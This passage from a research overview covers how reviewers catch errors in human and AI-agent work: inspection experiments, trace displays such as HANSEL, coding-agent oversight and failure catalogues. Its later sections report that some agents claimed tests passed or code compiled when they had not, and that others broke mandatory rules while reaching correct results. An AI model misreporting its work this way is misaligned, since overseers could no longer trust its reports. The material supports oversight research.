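The team meetings did not help. In the average meeting, a team of professionals found 5.0% of the known faults for the first time but left off its list another 6.7% that a member had already found. Porter and Votta suggest that colleagues may have talked reviewers out of some correct findings, or that reviewers had forgotten the details. An organisation that has several people review the same output should therefore keep their individual notes.

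### What happened when others repeated the experiment

Other researchers had mixed results with the same two specifications. *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques* (Fusaro, Lanubile and Visaggio, 1997) found no evidence that the procedures worked better than a checklist or unaided reading.

*Are the Perspectives Really Different?* (Regnell, Runeson and Thelin, 2000) summarises this experiment, which had 30 participants, and two others in universities. Miller, Wood and Roper (1998) tested 50 people. Those with procedures found significantly more faults in the cruise-control document than those with a checklist, but not in the water-level document. Sandahl and colleagues (1998) tested 24 people and found no significant advantage for the procedures.

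Both experiments with a clear gain therefore came from the group that invented the procedures. Of the three independent experiments, two found no gain and one found a gain on only one document. The independent teams did confirm some of the negative results. Checklists did no better than unaided reading in the one replication for which Regnell and colleagues report this comparison, and meetings brought no net improvement in the two for which they report the effect of meetings.

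A 1999 analysis by Hayes combined the original study with the four repetitions. Regnell and colleagues report that it found the effects differed too much between experiments to reflect a single benefit. Hayes noticed that participants in the two successful experiments knew the specifications' formal notation better and lived in the United States, where cruise control was more common than in Europe. The data could not show whether either difference mattered. If familiarity is the explanation, reviewers can benefit from a procedure only when they understand the material well enough to carry it out.

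Researchers have also tested a looser kind of procedure, in which reviewers read a document from the point of view of a user, a designer or a tester. Each reviewer builds something from the document, such as a set of test cases, and looks for faults along the way. Regnell and colleagues list three studies that compared this method with unaided reading, and all found gains. But the details suggest some limits:

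- In a study of 66 people, those with low or medium experience found more faults with the method, but highly experienced people did not improve significantly. People using the method also found fewer faults per hour.
- In a study at NASA, individual reviewers improved on general documents, such as one for a cash machine, but not significantly on NASA's own type of document.
- In a study of 48 people in Trondheim, more detailed instructions made the review take longer without raising the detection rate.

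In their own experiment, Regnell and colleagues gave each of 30 students one of the three points of view. The groups did not differ significantly in which faults they found. So giving reviewers different points of view doesn't guarantee that they will find different faults.

The results for experienced people resemble those of the DeepMind fact-checking experiment, in which quotations helped beginners but not experienced reviewers. People who already have a good method may gain little from following someone else's.

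### Attention, hypotheses and methods

The seemingly contradictory results of these experiments fit together better if the participants needed different kinds of help. A simple prompt helped code reviewers but not medical students, while naming the possibilities helped the medical students but not the people reviewing code or specifications.

Many of the code reviewers could recognise a password in a log file but weren't thinking about security. The prompt was enough to get them to think about it, and a checklist that pointed them towards security again added less.

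The medical students lacked a hypothesis. They were already trying to find the right diagnosis, so a reminder to consider alternatives gave them no new information. A list of diagnoses could help, but only if it included the one they hadn't thought of.

The people reviewing specifications had a list of fault types but no method for finding them. They needed a way to find two statements, perhaps 20 pages apart, that could not both be true. A checklist question such as "Are the requirements mutually consistent?" names the fault but leaves the reviewer to work out how to search for it.

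This interpretation came after the results, and none of these experiments compared a prompt, a list of hypotheses and a procedure on the same task. The participants and measures also differed between experiments. The failed replications show that a procedure may not help even when the task seems to need one.

The two flaws in the code experiment suggest that the same people can miss different faults for different reasons. Among reviewers who had only the security instruction, the most common reason for missing the password in the log was overlooking it, while the most common reason for missing the MD5 flaw was a lack of knowledge or experience. Even with a checklist, one reviewer didn't know how weak MD5 was and judged it "a good choice". Telling this reviewer that MD5 is too weak would be more useful than asking whether the encryption is strong enough.

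Anyone equipping reviewers can use hints to find out what the reviewers lack. In an earlier experiment that Braz and colleagues describe, developers who had missed a flaw were told that the code contained one and looked again. Many then found it, which suggests that they had lacked attention more than skill. If reviewers still can't find a fault after such a hint, the next hint could name the exact fault. Reviewers who then find it needed to know what to look for, and the rest need a method or more background knowledge.

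A prompt to check the search settings might be enough for 10 Ferris St, because anyone who looks at the location box can see that it doesn't say Detroit. A reviewer who doesn't know that Highland Park is a separate city needs to hear that the agent sometimes searches a neighbouring town. If the request had a dozen conditions and the agent had set them on several pages, even a reviewer who knew all this could lose track, and a procedure for comparing each condition with its setting would be worth the time.

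### What carries over to AI work

People who check an agent's work can miss faults for the same reasons: they may be thinking about the wrong thing, fail to imagine a particular fault, or have no good way to search a long record. It is therefore reasonable to expect similar remedies to help, but reviewing AI work differs from these tasks in several ways.

The researchers knew which faults were present when they wrote some of the instructions. The tailored code checklist contained only relevant questions, and the better version of the diagnosis list always included the correct diagnosis. Someone writing a checklist for an agent has to predict the faults from past failures, and a new model may fail in other ways. Some reviews will therefore resemble the cases in which the students' list lacked the correct diagnosis. With that list, students spent the most time and were more confident than the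 control group, but no more accurate.

The medical students also had to produce an answer, whereas a reviewer of AI work already has one. Having a specific answer to test could make the reviewer's task easier, but it could also make the reviewer less willing to look for alternatives. Kämmer and colleagues cite evidence that correct computer readings of heart tracings can help doctors, while incorrect ones can make them less accurate. An instruction that works for someone starting from scratch may work less well for someone who has already seen a fluent answer.

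The methods also differ in how much time they take. The specification reviewers had up to two hours for each document, and the diagnosis list added roughly one minute to a three-minute task. Reviewers who check many short outputs may not accept such an increase, and may tick the boxes without looking. A single prompt takes much less time, so it makes sense to try one first and keep procedures for faults that reviewers still miss.

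Recchia and colleagues ran the closest test with AI answers and found that GPT-4's list of checking questions did not make people more accurate. The questions did not target known failures, so this fits the results for general checklists.

### Checklists for automated judges

Developers also use language models to judge the output of other models, and often give these judges checklists. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama et al., 2025) tested whether checklists make the judges agree more closely with people. The judges were GPT-4o and seven smaller models. GPT-4o also wrote the checklists, using six methods, with questions such as whether a letter had about 250 words.

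The judges chose the better response in each of 885 pairs and scored 250 single responses from 1 to 5. Each judge assessed every pair and every single response ten times. The team compared judging without checklists, with a checklist every time, and with a checklist only where the judge's repeated verdicts had varied.

When the judges compared pairs, selective use often worked better than either alternative. The team found significant differences in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist type, but none when the judges scored single responses. No way of writing the checklists was best for every judge and task. Six of the eight judges did worst on the pairs without a checklist, but GPT-4o did worse with one type of checklist than with none.

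The team then removed questions one at a time to see which mattered, using one of the smallest judges. In the checklists that had reduced agreement with people, about 40% of the questions had contributed to the drop, though usually only a little. Yet the researchers read a sample of these questions and considered more than 85% usable, and many matched questions that people had written for the same task.

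Furuhashi and colleagues suspect that the human ratings are part of the problem. The experts who scored the single responses agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.35 on the easier tasks and 0.52 on the harder ones, so a sensible question can move a judge away from the average human score without making its judgment worse.

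## Showing an agent's work so that its errors can be found

An error in an agent's answer can come from any step the agent took or from something it never looked at. The 96 web tasks that Zhang and colleagues analysed while building HANSEL took an average of 12 steps across five web pages. If each of 12 steps had an independent 2% chance of going wrong, more than a fifth of runs would contain a faulty step. If a run had just one faulty step, a reviewer who checked three of the 12 at random would have a one-in-four chance of checking it.

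A reviewer who reads every step of an agent's trace can still miss an error, because the trace records only what the agent did. If the agent never scrolled down to the relevant part of a page, no step in the trace looks wrong. Designers have tried several ways of presenting an agent's work to help reviewers notice such errors. So far these displays have saved reviewers time, but none has clearly raised the share of errors that reviewers find.

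### What people miss in a full trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that used Magentic-UI, a system for watching, steering and checking an agent that uses a web browser. Magentic-UI's standard display shows the agent's plan, every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology firm ran three tasks at the same time. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and try again. The table leaves out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems.

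| Task | Wrong results | A fault behind them |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza from a certain restaurant in the cart | 1 of 9 | The log listed three added items, but the cart held two |
| Find every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 5 of 10 | The agent didn't scroll to the examples in the appetizer section |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | The agent guessed the youth ticket price |

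The aquarium task asked about two adults and two children visiting four times in a year. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate. The resulting total was plausible, and nothing in it showed that one of the prices was a guess. Only three of the six participants noticed the estimate, and none of those three reached the right answer.

The agent had made other choices that affected the result. Ticket prices changed from day to day and were lower for Washington State residents, but only two participants realised that the agent had assumed the family lived outside the state. The researchers did not count these default choices as errors unless a participant had asked for something different, so a stricter count could have been worse.

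Many participants looked mainly at the final result, or opened the trace only when something in the result seemed unlikely. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the official website but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it." The participant with the wrong pizza order did read the log but believed it.

### Flowcharts, citations and specifications

Participants found the full trace long and repetitive, so the team designed three shorter displays:

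- The flowchart shows the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- The citation display is a short written justification of the answer. Clicking an underlined phrase opens the matching screenshot.
- The specification lists the requirements that a correct answer must meet, each ticked or unticked, and the assumptions the agent made. For a train ticket on a Friday, one requirement is that the search covers Friday trains. For a museum membership, an assumption might be that the family won't bring guests.

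Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, used these displays to judge finished runs. The researchers had made the displays by hand, and the full trace was always available.

| Display | Correct judgments of wrong answers | Correct judgments of right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6 min 31 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6 min 30 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8 min 45 s |

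Participants did best on both kinds of answer with the specification, but they also took the longest with it. Some found it hard to relate the separate requirements to what the agent had done, and they opened the full trace more often than with the other displays.

The comparison is rough because each display came with its own three tasks, and those for the specification may have been easier. The gap between 39% and 65% is also only six judgments out of 23. For some tasks, the team accepted "insufficient information" as a correct judgment.

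### Why a reasonable process misled people

When people accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical".

An agent can follow a sensible plan and still get a step wrong. In the aquarium example, a sensible plan is to look up the price of passes and daily tickets, multiply by the number of visits, and subtract. That plan is the same even if the agent guesses the youth price. If nearly all answers, right or wrong, come with a sensible plan, the plan's likelihood ratio is close to 1, so seeing it barely helps a reviewer tell right answers from wrong ones. The flowchart emphasizes the plan most, which may be why it did worst.

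A description of the agent's process can still help reviewers notice a missing step. One participant rejected an answer because the task required the agent to check whether a review's author had a child, and the agent never did. But reviewers can notice a missing step this way only if they know which steps to expect.

Supporting evidence could also falsely reassure people. One person accepted a wrong answer because the display showed evidence for every criterion they could think of. Others didn't open all the screenshots attached to a claim, or thought they had checked thoroughly when they had missed something.

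### Requirements and assumptions beside the trace

For the final study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace. A green tick marked a requirement as met, a yellow question mark meant the agent had not found the information, and a red cross meant the evidence contradicted the requirement. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the reviewer to the relevant text and screenshot.

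Twelve new participants judged answers with this display and with the standard trace. Half the answers were wrong.

| Measure | Standard trace | New display | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
| Time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

Hedges' g expresses the difference between two averages relative to how much individual results vary:

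g = (average with the new display − average with the standard trace) ÷ standard deviation × correction for small samples

People recognised wrong answers 41 seconds faster with the new display. The standard deviation of these times, which measures how far they typically lie from their average, was about 62 seconds. Dividing −41 by 62 gives an effect size of about −0.67, or −0.65 after the correction. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The accuracy figure comes from a version of the formula for paired results.

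With so few participants, all three effects are uncertain. The plausible range for the time saved includes no saving, and the range for the change in confidence, from 0.01 to 1.88, barely excludes zero.

The published averages imply that people recognised 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two right answers that people rejected with the standard trace, not from finding more errors.

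One possible reason is that participants could use the web, and many did the task themselves, whichever display they had. Another is that the ticks were based on the agent's own account, so the researchers gave a requirement a green tick even if the trace wrongly recorded it as met. Reviewers who relied on the ticks were therefore still trusting the agent's reasoning, which may explain the extra confidence. One participant said a tick made the system seem "100% confident".

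People also tended to check the parts that were easy to confirm, such as the arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere. Every participant felt on at least one task that the agent had not searched thoroughly enough. One said they could check individual facts but not whether the search was complete. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that displays could also include paths the agent abandoned and the results of trying several approaches.

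### Restoring the pages behind an answer

HANSEL takes the reviewer back to the web pages as the agent left them. To find out how much of a trace a reviewer needs, two researchers labelled every step in the 96 runs. They counted a step as evidence if someone would need it to trace or verify how the agent reached its answer. Examples include search terms, filter settings and prices. Of the 1,177 steps, 297 (about 25%) were evidence. The rest included scrolling, loading home pages, failed attempts and abandoned searches.

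HANSEL selects and restores the evidence in four stages:

1. It converts the agent's log into a standard list of steps. Each entry has what the agent saw, its reasoning, its action and the web address.
2. It groups consecutive steps at the same address into one page visit.
3. A language model, GPT-5.4, receives the request, the answer and the list of steps. It picks out the pages on which the answer rests, and the text or settings to highlight.
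4. HANSEL opens those pages in a live browser window and repeats the agent's clicks, typing and scrolling. The search terms and filters are then back in place, with the evidence highlighted in red.

The model selected 227 pages, of which about 182 were evidence according to the researchers' labels, a precision of 80.2%. It missed about 29 other evidence pages, so it found 86.3% of the total, which is its recall. Missing a page is the more serious error because that page may contain the fault, whereas an irrelevant page only takes the reviewer a little time.

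Zhang and colleagues then had 14 people check eight answers, four of which were wrong. For half the tasks, participants used HANSEL, and for the other half they had links to the pages the agent had visited. They could see the full trace in both conditions. They had to submit the right answer, which meant correcting any mistakes as well as recognising them.

| Measure | Source links | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
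| Submitted the right answer when the agent was wrong | 60.7% | 67.9% |
| Submitted the right answer when the agent was right | 89.3% | 96.4% |
| Average time on tasks with a right final answer | 168 s | 130 s |
| Effort on those tasks (1 to 7) | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 4.8 | 6.1 |

On wrong answers, the number of correct results rose from 17 to 19 out of 28. The overall difference in accuracy was not significant, but the savings in time and effort were. People using source links often read the trace and repeated the agent's steps in their own browser. When they used HANSEL, they completed half of their successful checks without leaving the display.

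As with the specification, participants' confidence rose much more clearly than their accuracy. Some used the restored pages to start investigating for themselves, but others mainly checked that the agent had taken the expected actions, without examining whether those actions were right. A researcher watched every session and asked for correct answers, so people may check less carefully in everyday use.

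### Three views of the apartment search

One of the eight tasks was to find the cheapest student apartment in Detroit. The displays differ in what they show about the agent's search in Highland Park.

| What the reviewer gets | What it reveals about the location | How the reviewer can find the right apartment |
|---|---|---|
| A summary of the agent's work | Possibly nothing | Do the search again |
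| A link to the website | Possibly nothing, if the link doesn't preserve the search | Enter the city, filter and sort order again |
| The restored results page | "Highland Park, MI" in the location box | Change the location and keep the other settings |

A summary that mentions only the student filter, the sort by price and the cheapest listing would read the same whether the agent had searched in Highland Park or Detroit. If the agent had mistaken Highland Park for part of Detroit, it might even name Detroit in the summary.

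A source link may open the site without the agent's search settings. A careful reviewer would then enter Detroit, turn on the student filter, sort by price and get a different apartment than the agent did. That exposes the error, but the reviewer has to redo the whole task to find it and may still not know where the agent went wrong.

The location box on the restored page is differential evidence. The reviewer can also see that the student filter and sort order are correct and don't need changing.

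The highlights on the restored page mark settings that the agent used, so a condition the agent forgot may get no highlight. The reviewer also has to think to compare the page with the request. A specification would prompt that comparison by listing a requirement such as "the search covers Detroit", but a tick based on the agent's own account might be wrong. A sensible design would show the requirement next to the restored page and leave the box empty for the reviewer to tick, though neither team tested this.

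### What reviewers of coding agents check

Developers often rely on passing tests instead of reviewing an agent's code, even though code should be easier to review than a web search because a reviewer can run it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who use coding agents, 12 of them at one company. The developers rarely followed an agent's reasoning as it worked, and one said of the agent's steps, "I don't care what it does in between." When they reviewed the finished code, many assumed that the agent had followed its plan, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the code and the agent's summary.

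By contrast, another developer in the same study read and approved every line of important code. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) also found that experienced developers avoided accepting agents' code without review. But *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests (proposed changes to a project) have no record of a human review.

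*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on code that passes its tests but is wrong. Each of 36 people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that the supplied checks did not catch. The researchers had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers traced how far each review got:

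| Stage | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the supplied checks | 65 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, one through a generic check and one by reading the code.

Nearly everyone checked something, but often not the right thing. In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges, and the defective code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, and asking the agent to "check" its work wouldn't either. Even a sensible test with a cancelled charge would miss it. A test with a $50 charge and a $50 refund would reveal the defect, because the total should be zero and the code returns $50.

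Participants fixed the defect in 26 of 35 cases when they produced evidence that could reveal it, and in only 2 of 36 when they didn't. However, participants chose their own checks, and better programmers fixed more defects, so the experiment doesn't show that giving everyone the right test would work equally well. Five participants didn't realise that their tests had exposed the defect, so some reviewers would also need to know what result to expect.

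After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had done. On the next three, they fixed 51% of the hidden defects, up from 28%. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but they recognised the defect more often. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that future tools could explain what a passing check shows and point out requirements that no check has covered.

### How much a passing test or a success report is worth

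A passing test is good evidence only if faulty code would probably have failed it. Agents' tests often don't meet this standard. *FeatureArc* (2026) tested coding agents on software that changes over several stages. The agents wrote their own tests before the researchers ran hidden ones. The code passed the hidden tests 52.9% of the time when the agent's final tests passed, and 47.9% of the time when they failed. A reviewer who sees only that the agent's tests passed therefore learns very little about whether the code works.

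*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found a similar problem in changes that agents made to speed up programs. For most of the accepted changes that came with tests, the tests also passed on the old, slow code. Passing such a test has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is no evidence that the change worked. Measuring the program's speed before and after the change would give much better evidence, but reviewers asked for this in only 3% of cases.

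An agent's report that it ran the tests can be wrong. *AgentLens* (2026) describes overstated or unverifiable checks in 13 of 32 reviews of coding-agent runs. Some agents reported success after a check had failed, and others claimed that code compiled when they had not compiled it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) cites advice by Hasan and Biswas to tie such reports to the commands the agent ran, the changes it made and the resulting state of the system. A reviewer could then check the test output instead of relying on the agent's account of it.

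### What a correct result can hide

An agent sometimes gets the right result in the wrong way. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect score, meaning that the final database entries and the agent's last message were correct. In 48 of them, the agent broke at least one rule about how to do the task. For example, it sometimes added prices itself instead of using a calculator, as required. A reviewer can't tell from a correct sum whether the agent will calculate correctly next time.

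Similarly, *Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills* (2026) found other deviations in 162 of 175 runs with correct final numbers. Its checks and those in *Willful Disobedience* were automatic, and not every deviation they flagged does harm. The most common one in Claude's runs was writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message. But when an agent skips a customer's confirmation or a safety check, a reviewer who sees only the result can't detect the error. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for cases where the agent reaches the right end state but violates a mandatory constraint on the way.

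Working software can also contain faults that ordinary use doesn't reveal. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) found exploitable security flaws in more than 70% of the agent-written code that worked correctly in its tests. The reviewer has to look for these flaws specifically, as the code-review experiment by Braz and colleagues also suggests.

Some reviewers never get the record they need. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 24 systems that carry out scientific research. Developers had released code for 83% of them, but the traces or random seeds needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. Without a trace, reviewers can't tell, for instance, whether the system ran many experiments and reported only the best.

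### Which displays target likely failures

A tidier trace of an agent's run is still a general explanation. In a study of eight people, *AgentGUI* (2026) raised the share of correct answers from 80% to 93% on questions about a run, such as how the agent had spent its time and which files it had produced. That better understanding should help someone who already suspects a fault. But the study didn't test whether people noticed wrong results, and the display organises every run in the same way, whatever is likely to go wrong.

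Lists of requirements and assumptions come much closer to evidence about likely failures. Each requirement corresponds to a way the task can fail. The list of assumptions targets a failure that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw in their first study, where the agent filled gaps in its information with guesses. A reviewer who reads "The youth price is an estimate" knows exactly what to look up. The advantage shrinks when the agent's own account determines which requirements are ticked, or when the list omits an important assumption.

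HANSEL falls between a general explanation and evidence about likely failures. The model selects pages because the answer rests on them, not because agents often make mistakes there. But search terms and filters are also a common source of error for web agents. Two of the four wrong answers in the user study involved incorrect filtering or sorting, and another was the search in Highland Park. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future displays could flag the types of claim that agents often get wrong, which would require a record of agents' past mistakes.

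## Building a catalogue of agent failures by hand

Before a warning or a display can point to an agent's likely mistakes, someone has to find out what those mistakes are. Porter and his colleagues started from a taxonomy of requirements faults, and reviewers of agent work need something similar. A failure catalogue is a list of named failure modes with definitions, signs to look for and examples. Researchers have built several for AI agents, mostly by reading traces and sorting what went wrong. The work goes roughly in this order:

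1. Decide which task the catalogue covers and what counts as one failure.
2. Collect traces, including runs that appeared to succeed.
3. Read them and write free notes on what went wrong.
4. Group the notes into named failure modes.
5. Have two people label the same traces separately.
6. Measure how well they agree, and rewrite the definitions that they understood differently.
7. Repeat with new traces until these add little.

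Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) spent about 720 hours of work cataloguing the ways coding tools fail to fix reported bugs, in *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving*. A catalogue for one narrow task should take much less time.

### Fixing the task and the unit

Entries can be more precise when the task is narrower. A catalogue for apartment searches can have an entry such as "searched the wrong city". A catalogue for all web agents would need a broader entry, such as "used a wrong search setting", and one for all AI systems might need an entry as general as "made a factual error".

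A catalogue made for one kind of system may also fit another badly. MAST (Cemri et al., 2025) lists 14 failure modes for multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents work on a task together. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares these modes with the failures of agents that work for different people and keep their information private. Three MAST modes (repeating steps, losing the conversation history and restarting the conversation) don't arise there, because each agent has its own record of the conversation. Some of these agents' failures have no counterpart in MAST. The same act can also serve one agent's user and count as a failure for another's.

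The team also has to decide what to count, because one run can contain several faults and several people can report the same one. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) collected failures from research papers and from GitHub, where programmers share code and discuss bugs. They counted "episodes", each a single fault with its symptom and context. They split a discussion of three faults into three episodes and merged repeated descriptions of the same fault into one. Without such a rule, a long discussion of one bug could make that bug look common.

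A catalogue of failures for reviewers should also include runs in which the agent guessed and happened to be right, because its next guess may be wrong. Cemri and colleagues counted a run as a failure if it did not achieve the task's goal. By that definition, an agent that guesses a ticket price and happens to get the right total has not failed.

### Reading runs that appeared to succeed

If a team reads only the runs that a benchmark or other check has marked as failed, its catalogue will leave out the failures that reach reviewers unnoticed. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that faulty runs often finish without any error message.

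Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read successes as well as failures. The 900 traces covered three models and ten kinds of task, with 30 randomly chosen runs for each model on each kind of task. One successful run used a method that failed on a harder version of the same task. The agent had to copy two numbered lines from a long text file, and Granite 4 Small read the whole block of text from one line to the other, then correctly copied the first and last lines of the block. On the harder version, which asked for seven lines, it used the same method in six runs and failed in all six, because it had to count the lines without a tool.

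Liu and colleagues noticed something similar in code. The tool Agentless produced fixes that passed the tests for 13 bugs that human programmers had fixed by changing several files. In 12 of these cases, Agentless changed only one file. Some of these fixes may be good, but others may work for the tested cases and leave related code broken, so it is worth a reviewer's time to check the related code.

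Sound runs also provide a comparison, because a failure mode that turns up as often in them as in faulty runs doesn't help a reviewer tell the two apart. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the MAST modes to both successful and failed runs and found that verification failures, such as approving a wrong result, strongly predicted that the task would fail.

### From notes to named failure modes

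At first, readers should just describe what happened. Liu and colleagues had two experienced Python programmers read 50 traces separately and propose their own categories. They then met, merged overlapping categories and clarified ambiguous ones, which left nine. Researchers call this open coding. Roig worked similarly, noting a pattern when it first appeared, watching for it to recur, and checking whether the models already reviewed had shown it too.

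Suppose the notes on some apartment searches read as follows:

- searched Highland Park, not Detroit;
- typed "Detroit", but the site switched to a suburb;
- left the student filter off;
- sorted by newest and took the top listing as the cheapest.

Li and colleagues merged labels that referred to the same mechanism. They kept similar-looking failures apart if they differed in cause, in the signs that reveal them or in the repair they need. By this rule, a developer would treat the two notes about location as separate failure modes, because one needs a change to the agent and the other a change to how it handles the site. A reviewer could treat them as one, because checking the location box reveals both.

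Recording where a run went wrong also helps. Liu and colleagues asked their coders to label the failure mode and mark the step where the decisive failure occurred. In the search for a Detroit apartment, the wrong address appears only at the end, but the decisive step is the one that set the location. A reviewer who knows that such searches usually go wrong at this step can go straight to it.

### Measuring agreement

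If two careful people read the same definition and label the same trace differently, reviewers will have trouble with the definition too. The simplest measure is the share of traces on which the two agree, but some of that agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose Ana and Ben each read 100 apartment searches and decide whether the agent searched the wrong place.

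| | Ben says yes | Ben says no |
|---|---|---|
| Ana says yes | 15 | 5 |
| Ana says no | 10 | 70 |

They agree on 85 of the 100 searches. Ana says yes to 20% of them and Ben to 25%. If they gave out their labels at these rates without regard to the trace, both would say yes 0.20 × 0.25 = 5% of the time and both would say no 0.80 × 0.75 = 60% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 65%, and

kappa = (0.85 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65) = 0.57

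Liu and colleagues use a common convention that counts values above 0.6 as substantial agreement, so Ana and Ben fall just short. They should look at the 15 searches they disagree on. Perhaps Ben said yes whenever the agent searched an area larger than Detroit, and Ana did not. If so, they can revise the definition to specify whether those searches count.

Li and colleagues had to do this on a larger scale. In their pilot, kappa was only about 0.3 to 0.4, so they rewrote the definitions and added rules for borderline cases. Under one rule, a wrong answer caused by misunderstanding the goal counts as a failure at the stage of understanding the goal. A second person later labelled a sample without seeing the earlier labels. Kappa for the type of failure was 0.65 on 150 GitHub episodes and 0.72 on 80 records from papers.

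Kappa can be low even when people rarely disagree. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had two scientists judge each of 908 criticisms from human and AI reviews of research papers. The scientists agreed 85.8% of the time on whether a criticism was correct, but kappa was 0.28 because most of the criticisms were correct. Two people who each call about 89% of them correct would agree about 80% of the time by chance, which leaves little room to agree more often than chance.

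The team therefore preferred another measure, Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to such lopsided labels and came out at 0.82. But the low kappa also reflects real disagreement. If each scientist rejected 11% of the criticisms as incorrect, the published figures imply that both rejected only about a fifth of those that at least one rejected. Failure modes are often rare too, so it is worth reporting, for each mode, how many cases both people marked out of those that at least one marked. For Ana and Ben this is 15 out of 30.

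A label can have a high kappa without being useful. Two people would probably agree very well on when to apply the label "the answer is wrong", but that label wouldn't help a reviewer decide where to look.

### When to stop

A team can stop reviewing traces when new ones no longer reveal new failure modes, which researchers call saturation. Liu and colleagues chose a random sample of 150 bugs in advance and, after labelling them all, found that the revised categories from their 50-trace pilot covered every failure. This result holds only for the kind of work they sampled, which was three tools, all using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fixing bugs in Python projects.

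If a failure mode occurs in 5% of runs, the chance that 60 randomly chosen traces contain no example is about 5% (0.95^60). So if 60 new traces reveal no new failure modes, the catalogue is unlikely to be missing a particular mode this common, provided the readers would recognise it. A mode that occurs in 1% of runs would be absent from 60 traces more than half the time, so teams need other sources, such as complaints and incident reports, to find rare but harmful failures.

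In a stricter test, Li and colleagues fixed their catalogue and then applied it to 12 studies from a later period. Of the 69 failures, 68 fitted an existing type. But the catalogue has 65 types, including a few catch-all ones, which makes a fit easier.

### What the catalogues contain

The table compares five catalogues. Only three come with a measure of how well people agreed on the failure labels.

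| Catalogue | Cases | Labels | Kappa | Common failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAST | Traces of multi-agent systems | 14 modes in 3 groups | 0.88, on 15 traces | Ignoring explicit instructions (11.8%), approving wrong results (9.1%) |
| Liu and colleagues | 150 bugs that at least one of three tools failed to fix | 25 modes in 9 categories, plus the decisive step | 0.72 to 0.77 | Errors in writing the fix; for agents, also errors in testing and revising it |
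| Roig | 900 traces, successes included | 4 recurring patterns | None given | Guessing the names and values in a database |
| Li and colleagues | 1,196 episodes from GitHub and 397 records from papers | 65 types in 16 families | 0.65 (GitHub), 0.72 (papers) | GitHub: an outside tool or service failed (26.3%); papers: the agent misread its input (8.6%) |
| Kim, Yoon and colleagues | 260 comments by scientists on AI-written reviews | 16 weaknesses | None given for the sorting | Ignoring what is normal in the field (54 comments) |

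Roig's four patterns are the easiest to remember:

- The agent acts before it looks, for example by guessing the name of a database table.
- It replaces something missing with something similar.
- Irrelevant data distracts it.
- It breaks down when a task becomes long or demanding, and may repeat the same text endlessly.

The most common failures depend on how a system works as well as on the model inside it. Liu and colleagues studied three tools that used the same model. One of them, Agentless, follows fixed stages, and 51.3% of the bugs it failed to fix involved an error in finding the right code. The other two were agents that chose their own steps. In about half of their failures, something went wrong while they were testing and revising the fix, a stage that Agentless doesn't have. A reviewer who switches tools may therefore need a different list of common failures even if the model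 stays the same.

The catalogues also have limited overlap. Li and colleagues judged that 39 of 50 randomly chosen GitHub episodes did not fit any MAST mode. MAST makes finer distinctions about how agents work together, while the larger catalogue also covers outside tools and services.

### A catalogue from experts' comments

A team can also build a catalogue without reading traces, by asking experts what is wrong with the agents' work. Kim, Yoon and colleagues recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours judging human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The AI reviews came from agents running GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The scientists could add written comments, and 392 of these described a specific strength or weakness of the AI reviews. The researchers sorted these 392 comments by hand into 16 weaknesses and six strengths.

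Five weaknesses account for 189 of the 260 critical comments:

| Weakness of the AI review | Comments |
|---|---|
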